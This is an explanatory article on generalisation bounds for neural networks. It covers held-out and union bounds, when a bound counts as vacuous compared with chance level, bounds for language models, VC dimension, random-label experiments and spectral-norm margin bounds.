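# Tightness and non-vacuousness of generalisation bounds for neural networks

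## What is a generalisation bound, and what does its number mean?

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on how often a trained classifier will err on new data from the same source as its training data. Such bounds are part of statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to a finite sample will work outside it. For decades, the limits that theorists could prove for neural networks were above 100%, which is uninformative because no classifier can err more than 100% of the time, even though the networks did work on new data. Since 2017, researchers have computed limits below 100% for some networks, and a few of these are close to the same network's error rate on a test set. How informative such a limit is depends on exactly what it limits and on how the network was chosen.

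### Risk, training error and the gap

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. The 0–1 loss scores each answer: 1 if the label is wrong, 0 if it is right. Suppose that examples, each an input with its correct label, come from some unknown probability distribution $D$. The risk of a classifier $h$ is its expected loss on a fresh example,

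$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[h(x)\neq y\right],$$

which for this loss is just the true error rate. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows $D$. What anyone can compute is the share of errors on $n$ examples in hand,

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i)\neq y_i\right].$$

On the examples that trained the classifier, this share is the training error. On examples kept out of training, it is the test error.

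The test error of a finished classifier is an unbiased estimate of the risk, meaning that it is right on average. The training error is biased because training selects a classifier partly for making few errors on the training examples. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives this bias as the reason generalisation bounds are needed. The bias can be extreme. A large enough network can fit randomly assigned labels with zero training error, which then carries no information about its error on new data.

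The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) spells out the equivalent decomposition of the risk into the training error plus the gap. Many theorems limit only the gap, but a classifier can generalise well, in the sense of having a small gap, and still be useless. For example, with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "7" has a risk of 90%, a training error of about 90% and a gap of about zero. If a theorem limits the gap to five percentage points, the risk is at most the training error plus five points.

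Writing a bound as "training error plus a penalty" is also only a convention. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, call this linear form arbitrary and look for any function of the error count that limits the risk directly, since the risk is what matters in practice. Used without qualification, "bound" means a limit on the risk, and a bound's value for a particular trained classifier is called a certificate.

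### The i.i.d. assumption and four datasets

The bounds assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same $D$ and none depends on the others. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent draws from $D$ the one unverifiable assumption in the framework and warns that every result is only as strong as that assumption. The tutorial's running example is forecasting rain, where independence is a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart.

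Most of the certificates that researchers have published for neural networks concern four collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images | Labelled images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | objects and animals, 32×32 pixels, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | as CIFAR-10, with finer classes | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
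| ImageNet | photographs from the web | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |

"ImageNet" here means the subset that a yearly recognition contest has used since 2012. The contest's organisers keep the labels of its 100,000 test images hidden (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*), so researchers normally measure test error on the 50,000 validation images instead.

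None of these datasets is strictly an i.i.d. sample. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, about 250 people wrote the MNIST training digits, so many of the images are in the same person's handwriting. Other people wrote the test digits, and the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, whereas independent draws would give uneven counts. ImageNet has exactly 50 validation images per class but between 732 and 1,300 training images per class. Papers on bounds generally treat the sets as i.i.d. anyway. This is probably harmless when comparing two bounds on the same data, but less so when reading a certificate literally to its last decimal place.

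Risk counts any disagreement with the annotators' labels as an error, even when the label is wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels.

A change of data source does far more damage than any of this. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the original collection procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to build new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and each point of accuracy gained on an old set brought more than a point on the new one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of testing on the old sets had inflated the old scores. The careful attempt to reproduce the original distribution $D$ had apparently produced a slightly different and harder one, which a certificate for $D$ does not cover.

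### The held-out bound for one fixed predictor

The simplest bound needs no theory of learning. It uses the number of errors, $k$, that the trained model makes on $m$ labelled examples that played no part in training. Langford derives the "test set bound" from this count. This report calls it the held-out bound and uses it as the baseline for more elaborate bounds.

Because the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the test examples, each example works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability $p = R(h)$. The chance of $k$ or fewer errors is the lower tail of a binomial distribution,

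$$\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{m-j},$$

and this chance falls as $p$ rises. Choose a small failure probability $\delta$, say 0.05. The bound is the largest error rate under which a count as low as the observed one would still have probability at least $\delta$:

$$\bar p(k)=\max\{p:\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p)\ge\delta\}.$$

The bound fails when the true rate $p$ exceeds $\bar p(k)$, which happens exactly when $\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p)<\delta$. If no count $k$ satisfies this inequality, the bound cannot fail. Otherwise, let $\kappa$ be the largest count that does. Since $\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p)$ grows with $k$, the bound fails only if there are $\kappa$ or fewer test errors. The probability of that is $\mathrm{Bin}(m,\kappa,p)$, which is below $\delta$ by the choice of $\kappa$.

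Leboeuf and colleagues gave a formal proof of what Langford had argued from pictures, and they stress that no step in it is an approximation. Without further assumptions about $D$, no one can get a tighter bound from the same count.

Inverting the binomial tail takes a computer. Formulas that fit on a line come from loosening it, in two stages. For any $\lambda>0$, Markov's inequality applied to $e^{-\lambda K}$, where $K$ is the random number of errors, gives

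$$\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p)\le e^{\lambda k}\left(pe^{-\lambda}+1-p\right)^{m}.$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ turns the right-hand side into $e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}(k/m\,\|\,p)}$ whenever $k/m<p$. Here

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two coins with error probabilities $q$ and $p$: a measure of how surprising a rate $q$ would be if the true rate were $p$. Setting the exponential equal to $\delta$ yields

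$$R(h)\le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k}{m},\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right),\qquad \mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,c)=\max\{p:\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)\le c\}.$$

This function, the binary KL inverse, gives the largest true error rate for which the relative entropy between the observed rate $q$ and the true rate is at most $c$. PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average risk of a distribution over predictors, use the same inverse with a larger $c$.

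The second loosening uses the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)\ge 2(p-q)^2$ and arrives at Hoeffding's bound, the version in most textbooks:

$$R(h)\le \frac{k}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose a network gets 180 of 10,000 test images wrong, a test error of 1.8%. At 95% confidence, the three methods give the limits in the middle column below. The outer columns show the extremes.

| Method | 0 errors | 180 errors | 5,000 errors |
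|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.22% | 3.02% | 51.22% |
| Binary KL inverse | 0.03% | 2.14% | 51.22% |
| Exact binomial tail | 0.03% | 2.03% | 50.83% |

Hoeffding's formula adds 1.22 percentage points whatever the error count. This margin is reasonable near an error rate of 50%, where the standard deviation of a coin toss is largest, but larger than necessary at 1.8%, where the standard deviation is about a quarter as large. Good image classifiers have low error rates, so the choice of formula can matter more than refinements elsewhere in a proof.

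Many experimenters report a normal approximation, the mean plus or minus some multiple of the estimated standard deviation, instead of using any of the three methods. For 180 errors this would do no harm, and the one-sided 95% limit would be 2.02%. Langford objects to it because with zero test errors the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point at zero, even though a finite test can't establish that the true error rate is zero.

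### What the 95% refers to

In the phrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample", only the sample is random. If we repeatedly drew 10,000 fresh test images and computed an upper limit from each set for the same network, with $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of those limits would lie at or above the network's risk.

Once the test set has been drawn, the limit of 2.03% is either right or wrong. The 95% is not the probability that this network's risk lies below 2.03%, because such a probability requires a prior belief about the risk, and the theorem uses none. It is also unrelated to the share of correct predictions. The guarantee applies to each certificate separately, so if twenty laboratories each publish a correctly computed 95% certificate from separate data, one of the twenty may well be false.

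Raising the confidence level increases the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. For 180 errors, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the exact limit from 2.03% to about 2.25%.

*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that information-theoretic bounds usually limit the expected gap, which is an average over all the samples that might have arisen. Such a bound can be informative about a learning method, but by itself it does not certify the network from one particular training run.

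### Choosing the predictor with the data

The held-out bound is no longer valid if the same examples help to choose the classifier. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random between two equally common classes, and all are tested on the same 100 examples. Each has a risk of exactly 50%, but the one with the fewest errors will typically make about 34. The exact held-out bound for 34 errors in 100 is about 43%, which is below the true risk. This would rarely happen for a single classifier chosen before the test, but it is common when the best of 1,000 is chosen by its test results.

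The repair is to make the bound hold for every candidate at once. Let $H$ be a finite class of classifiers, listed before anyone sees the data. For each one, apply the held-out argument to the $n$ training examples with failure probability $\delta/|H|$ in place of $\delta$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any of the $|H|$ limits fails is at most $|H|\cdot\delta/|H|=\delta$. With Hoeffding's formula this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in $H$ simultaneously,

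$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The guarantee now holds for every member of $H$ at once, so training may pick any of them by any method. In the guessing contest, the limit for the winner rises to about 56%, and this limit holds. The new term, $\ln|H|$, is the complexity term. Every bound computed from training examples has one in some form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the two-sided version, which limits the absolute difference between risk and training error and has $2|H|$ instead of $|H|$.

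The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so a modest amount of choice loosens it only slightly. Suppose that the network with 180 test errors was the best of 1,000 that a team had tried on the same 10,000 images. The exact limit, computed with $\delta/1000$, rises from 2.03% to about 2.37%. This correction requires the team to fix the list of candidates in advance. No such list exists for a public test set that researchers have used for years to guide their choices.

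When the classifier makes no training errors, the penalty can shrink faster. A classifier with risk above $\varepsilon$ classifies all $n$ independent examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Summing this bound over the class $H$ and setting the total equal to $\delta$ gives $R(h)\le(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, with no square root.

Classifiers can also get unequal shares of $\delta$. Langford gives each classifier a weight $P(h)$, fixed before the data arrive, and replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$. The weights must sum to at most 1. In the rain example, the rule "it never rains" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. The exact 90% interval for its true error is 30% to 47% if those are test days, and 26% to 51% if they are training days and the forecaster gave the rule a weight of 0.1 beforehand. Weights can also come from a code, in which a classifier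 that takes $b$ bits to describe gets weight $2^{-b}$ and a complexity term of $b\ln 2$. This is called the "Occam's razor bound" because shorter descriptions get smaller penalties.

A better proof cannot remove the penalty in general. For any choice of weights, sample size, error count and $\delta$, Langford constructs a learning problem on which the bound fails with probability at least $\delta-\delta^2$, nearly the full $\delta$ allowed. Any real improvement therefore has to use extra information about the problem. That information might come from the overlap between classifiers' failures. The union bound adds up failure probabilities as though no two classifiers ever failed together, but networks with nearly equal parameters make nearly the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all the classifiers in $H$ are the same function, the held-out bound would be valid with no penalty.

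The held-out bound is simple and tight, but it requires labelled data that could otherwise be used for training. Langford notes that for some natural pairings of algorithm and problem, returning the held-out examples to the training set reduces the true error from 50% to zero. Bounds computed on the training set allow all the labelled examples to be used for training, and may also help explain why learning succeeded. However, many of these bounds are loose, as *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* acknowledges.

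## Below what value does a bound say anything?

Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is no smaller than the largest value the loss can take, which is 1 for an error rate. A vacuous bound can still be valid. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) gives the example of a formula that returns 2 for every network and every sample.

Any bound below the largest possible loss is non-vacuous. That is a low bar, and there are at least three higher ones.

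### Four thresholds

The threshold of 1 is an even weaker test than it seems, because some formulas can't exceed it. Hoeffding's formula adds a penalty to the training error, so it can give a value above 1, but the binary KL inverse is always below 1 unless the training error is 100%, because $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network on two-class MNIST images with random labels, for which every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. They reported an error bound of 135.2%, which is the square-root penalty alone, and called it vacuous. Putting the same complexity and the network's training error of 11.2% into the binary KL inverse gives a bound of about 98.9%, which is technically non-vacuous but no more useful than 135.2%.

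Chance level is a more meaningful threshold. With $K$ classes, uniform random guessing has an error rate of exactly $1-1/K$ on any data. Guessing requires no training, so a bound at or above this rate gives no reason to prefer the network to guessing. Dziugaite and Roy describe one of their bounds as "nonvacuous, but trivial" because it lay between 50% and 100% on a two-class problem. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) likewise calls a bound "nearly vacuous" if it cannot get below 1/2.

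A classifier can also ignore the input by always predicting the most common class. Its error rate is then one minus that class's share of the data, which equals chance level on balanced data and is lower otherwise. In MNIST, which is slightly unbalanced, the digit 1 makes up 6,742 of the 60,000 training images, so always answering "1" gives an error rate of about 88.8% instead of 90%. The difference matters more when one class dominates. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that approves every payment errs 0.1% of the time. An error bound of 2% for a fraud detector is far below chance level, but it doesn't establish that the detector is better than approving everything.

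The strictest threshold is the error rate that someone would accept in use, which depends on the application. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtained an error bound of 11.6% on ten-class MNIST, far below the 90% expected from random guessing. A machine that misread each digit independently with that probability would still get only 54% of five-digit postcodes entirely right. With their bound of 1.4%, for which they used half of the training data to fix the prior, the figure would be 93%.

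### Published bounds against chance level

Few papers print chance level next to their bounds, although it changes how the numbers look. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, at 96.5%. Lotfi and colleagues later included this result in a table of non-vacuous bounds that also covers Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten equal classes. The table below compares some of these figures with chance level.

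| Dataset | Bound on error | Chance level | Accuracy implied by the bound | Accuracy of guessing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes | 16.1% | 50% | at least 83.9% | 50% | Dziugaite and Roy |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6% | 90% | at least 8.4% | 10% | Lotfi and colleagues, for an earlier method |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90% | at least 10.0% | 10% | Lotfi and colleagues, for an earlier method |
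| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 90% | at least 41.8% | 10% | Lotfi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 99% | at least 5.4% | 1% | Lotfi and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 99.9% | at least 3.5% | 0.1% | Zhou and colleagues |

The Fashion-MNIST figure is non-vacuous only in the literal sense. The CIFAR-10 figure of 90.0% equals the error rate of random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues give it as 89.9% elsewhere in the same paper, but the 0.1-point difference means little because their bounds vary by about half a point between runs. Their list of non-vacuous bounds even includes several entries of 100%.

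The ImageNet bound of 96.5% is the highest in the table, but it rules out, at 95% confidence, that the network has only memorised its training images and guesses on all others. Such a network would have a risk of 99.9%, whereas the bound implies that the network recognises new images at least 35 times as often as guessing would. The Fashion-MNIST bound of 91.6% does not rule out guessing on new images, because guessing there gives a risk of 90%.

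A bound just under chance doesn't show how good the network is. The pruned ImageNet network of Zhou and colleagues had a validation accuracy of 60%, but their bound would also have held for a network with an accuracy of 4%. They call their bounds "far from tight" and estimate that a useful one would require compressing a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy to 30 KiB, instead of the 350 KiB they achieved. The binary KL inverse would then give an error bound of about 32%, compared with a test error of 30%.

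There is no agreed way to measure how far below chance a bound lies. The CIFAR-10 bound of 58.2% is 31.8 percentage points below chance, while the ImageNet bound is 3.4 points below. But the ImageNet bound guarantees about 35 times the accuracy of guessing, and the CIFAR-10 bound about 4 times. The gap also depends on what counts as an error. If a prediction counts as correct whenever the right label is among the network's five best guesses, chance error on ImageNet drops to 99.5%, and the bound of Zhou and colleagues drops to 89%.

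### One theorem can give both kinds of bound

Whether a theorem gives a vacuous bound depends on the network and sample to which it is applied. Dziugaite and Roy used the same theorem, images and architecture (one hidden layer of 600 units) in two experiments. The bound was 16.1% with the true labels and vacuous with random labels. Lotfi and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where all their bounds rose to 100% when they shuffled the labels. A good bound should be vacuous on random labels, since no network can generalise from them.

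Sample size has an equally large effect. Take the union bound with unequal weights, and a network whose description takes about 1.8 kilobytes, which makes the complexity term 10,000. If the network makes no training errors, Hoeffding's form of the bound at 95% confidence is

$$R(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{10{,}003}{2n}}.$$

This bound falls below 100% at about 5,000 examples, below 90% at 6,200, below 50% at 20,000 and below 10% at 500,000. The formula for zero training errors, which has no square root, falls below 100% only at about 10,000 examples but reaches 10% at 100,000. So which formula is better depends on the threshold. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* compares vacuous bounds using a measure called NVAC, which is roughly the number of examples a bound would need to become non-vacuous.

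The choice of formula can also determine whether a bound is vacuous at a fixed sample size. Zhou and colleagues used a form of the PAC-Bayes bound that, like the binary KL inverse, is much tighter than Hoeffding's when the complexity term is large relative to the sample. They obtained an error bound of 96.5% for an ImageNet network with 35% training error. With the same compressed size and the same 1.28 million images, the square-root formula would have given about 123%.

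### Losses with no maximum

Developers usually train networks by minimising cross-entropy instead of the error rate. The network assigns a probability to every possible label, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the correct label. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. The loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so there is no largest possible loss to serve as a threshold. Hoeffding's bound does not apply either, because it requires a loss with a finite range.

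One remedy is to clamp probabilities below some minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of $10^{-5}$, the loss cannot exceed 11.5 nats. Dividing by 11.5 gives a loss between 0 and 1, which looks like an error rate but has a very different chance level. Uniform guessing among ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats, or 0.2 after rescaling, so a bound of 0.4 would be twice as bad as guessing.

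For language models the usual remedy is smoothing. A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mix the model's prediction $p$ with a uniform guess:

$$\tilde p = (1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V},\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

No token now has a probability below $\alpha/V$, so the loss is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. A small $\alpha$ keeps this maximum high and loosens the bound, but a large $\alpha$ makes good predictions worse. Lotfi and colleagues choose the best value after training and count the choice as part of the model's description. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the same smoothing.

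The maximum of the smoothed loss is a poor threshold because it depends on $\alpha$. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token for any $\alpha$, which is $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ below the maximum. For GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits, and the maximum is 18.9 bits when $\alpha=0.1$. Lotfi and colleagues therefore call a bound vacuous if it is no better than guessing. This standard is stricter than the one in their image paper of the year before, which listed an error bound of 91.6% for ten classes as non-vacuous, although guessing gives an error of 90%.

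A heavily compressed version of the smallest GPT-2 had a bound of 12.12 bits per token, below the 15.62 bits of random guessing. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits. The uncompressed model had a much better validation loss, 4.35 bits, but a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits. A vacuous bound is therefore no evidence that a model is bad. The compressed model often produced ungrammatical text despite its non-vacuous bound.

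Whether a bound is vacuous can also depend on the loss. When Lotfi and colleagues compressed the model using LoRA, a low-rank method, without their second technique, the best bound on the rate of wrong next-token predictions was 100%, but the best bound on bits per token was 13.09, well below the value for random guessing.

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline for a language model. Some tokens are much more common than others, so a predictor that used only each token's overall frequency would need fewer than $\log_2 V$ bits per token. This predictor is the counterpart of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, and a bound that beat it would show that the model had learned something about context.

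More recent bounds fall further below the threshold at which a bound becomes vacuous. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts it at $\ln V\approx 11$ nats per token, the same threshold in different units. In the paper's worked example, which is typical of large models, the training loss is around 2 nats and the bound is about 3.8 nats, roughly a third of the loss from uniform guessing. This bound isn't directly comparable with the 12.12 bits (8.4 nats) for GPT-2, because the GPT-2 bound applies to whole new documents, while this one applies to new next tokens after contexts already in the training data.

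### Can a vacuous bound still be evidence?

Dziugaite and Roy objected to the view, held by many theorists before 2017, that their bounds for neural networks, though loose, explained generalisation at least qualitatively. If a theorem limits the risk of any network with small weights to 135%, then knowing that a trained network has small weights implies nothing about its error on new data, because every network satisfies that limit. The small weights may still be the reason why the network generalises, but the theorem hasn't established it. Dziugaite and Roy added that someone might yet derive a non-vacuous bound from the same assumptions.

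Zhou and colleagues see a bound as qualitative evidence that some property of real networks, such as compressibility, matters for generalisation. A loose bound can provide this evidence, and the error rate itself can be measured on held-out data. They place their own paper in this tradition, but they also argue that the link between compression and generalisation is non-trivial because their bounds are non-vacuous, so they don't treat the threshold as irrelevant.

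The two positions are compatible up to a point. Dziugaite and Roy are right that a vacuous bound proves nothing about the network in hand. The qualitative case for such a bound has to rest on other evidence, most naturally experiments in which the bound rises and falls with the measured generalisation gap. A bound of 5,000% for one network and 50,000% for another would be interesting if the second network reliably generalised worse. But the evidence would then be the correlation, and an unproved formula that tracked the gap equally well would be just as good.

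Many bounds fail this empirical test as well. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on Fashion-MNIST and computed its path norm, a measure of weight size that adds up the products of weights along every path through the network. With one common training algorithm, the norm started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With another algorithm at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall as the training set grew. Cutting that algorithm's learning rate to a tenth raised the norm above 100,000, while the test error barely changed.

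A better-regarded PAC-Bayes measure varied less under such changes, but its values were nearly the same on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the network's test error differed clearly between them. Zhang and Louis still think generalisation measures are most useful as diagnostics, and they ask anyone proposing a new one to test it this way first.

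## Why do bounds based on network size or weight norms exceed one?

The union bound is useless for neural networks because they have so many possible weight settings. Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST network with 600 hidden units has about 471,000 weights. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these weights have $2^{32\times 471{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 10.4 million. With 55,000 training images, Hoeffding's form of the union bound adds about 975 percentage points to the training error.

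Theorists can also measure a class of networks in subtler ways than counting its members, such as by the variety of labellings that the architecture can produce or the size of the trained weights. For networks of practical size, these measures often give even larger bounds than counting does.

### VC dimension

Many weight settings give identical labels on any set of images, so counting settings counts the same behaviour many times. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension avoids this because it depends only on the labels the classifiers produce. A class of two-way classifiers shatters a set of inputs if every possible labelling of the set comes from some classifier in the class. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane can split any three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four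 points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

On $n\ge d$ inputs, a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings, even if the class is infinite. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, this is a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ labellings that exist, and a union bound over labellings gives a useful result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

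$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on neither the network nor the data.

For their MNIST networks, Dziugaite and Roy calculated upper bounds of 26 million to 187 million on the VC dimension. With 55,000 training images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ ranges from about 22 to 58, so the penalty is 2,200% to 5,800% before multiplying by $C$. The networks' test errors were all below 2%.

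A sharper estimate of the VC dimension would not help much. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) studies ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It shows that the largest VC dimension of such networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. A VC bound therefore typically falls below 100% only when there are at least as many examples as weights. Dziugaite and Roy point out that 72 hidden units are already too many on MNIST. The first layer alone then has $784\times72=56{,}448$ weights.

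The VC bound is this pessimistic because it has to hold for every data distribution, including the least favourable. A VC dimension above $n$ means only that the network can fit every labelling of some set of $n$ inputs, and it might not be able to do so for $n$ real photographs.

### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) found that they are very close to one for common networks. Zhang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained several networks exactly as before. The table shows their results without explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

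| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, without retuning. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only $2n+k$ weights to fit any labelling of $n$ distinct inputs with $k$ coordinates each. The CIFAR-10 training set therefore requires about 103,000 weights, far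 fewer than any network in the table has.

The experiment closely resembles the definition of Rademacher complexity, another measure of a class. For classifiers with outputs $\pm1$, it is

$$\mathfrak R_n(H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. This is the average success of the class at fitting coin tosses on the actual training inputs, so it takes account of the images in a way that the VC dimension does not. The corresponding bound is

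$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\mathfrak R_n(H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the class can fit every random labelling, then $\mathfrak R_n(H)=1$ and the bound exceeds 100%.

More generally, the experiment shows that a bound is uninformative for these networks if it depends only on the architecture, the sample size and the training error. With random labels from ten classes, every classifier has a risk of 90%, so if training still reaches zero error, a valid bound must be at least 90%. Training on the true labels gives the same architecture, sample size and training error, so the bound must be at least 90% there too, which is chance level. VC bounds therefore cannot be useful for these networks, and neither can Rademacher bounds for the class of all networks with the same architecture.

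It also rules out useful bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained network's loss on any input. Uniform stability is defined for a training algorithm as the worst case over all datasets, so it has the same value for true and random labels.

The experiment does not rule out non-vacuous bounds that depend on the trained weights, on how confidently the network classifies its training examples, or on the length of the network's description, because these quantities can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this exception, writing that their reasoning applies "unless we further restrict the network". Regularisation can sometimes provide such a restriction. With weight decay, their AlexNet could no longer fit random labels on CIFAR-10, although Inception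 and the fully connected networks still could.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that any restriction on the class that explains generalisation must depend on the data. If training reached only a small, simple part of the class whatever the data, the training error on random labels would have been high, and the experiment found that it was not.

### Weight norms and margins

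An obvious restriction is on the size of the trained weights. Bounds based on it usually also involve the margin of each training example, which is the network's output for the correct label minus its highest output for any other label. The margin is positive when the network is right, and larger when it is more confident. These bounds count a training example as an error if its margin is at most some threshold $\gamma$, which allows the penalty to depend on the size of the weights instead of their number.

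The best-known bound of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$, it is

$$R(h)\le\hat R_\gamma(h)+\tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,\mathcal C(A)}{\gamma n}\ln w_{\max}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$\mathcal C(A)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

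Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with margins of at most $\gamma$, $w_{\max}$ is the largest layer width, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The norm $\|X\|$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. It grows like $\sqrt n$, so the penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if nothing else changes. The spectral norm $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a vector. $M_i$ is a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as zero or the initial weights, and the $(2,1)$ norm is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns.

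The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite set that approximates all of them on the training inputs. An approximation error in one layer passes through all the later layers, each of which can stretch it by up to its spectral norm. The bound therefore contains a product of spectral norms, which grows exponentially with depth. If every layer has a spectral norm of 3, the product is 243 for five layers and about 390 million for eighteen. The second factor grows more slowly, in proportion to $L^{3/2}$ for $L$ similar layers. With zero reference matrices, each ratio inside its sum can be as large as the layer's width.

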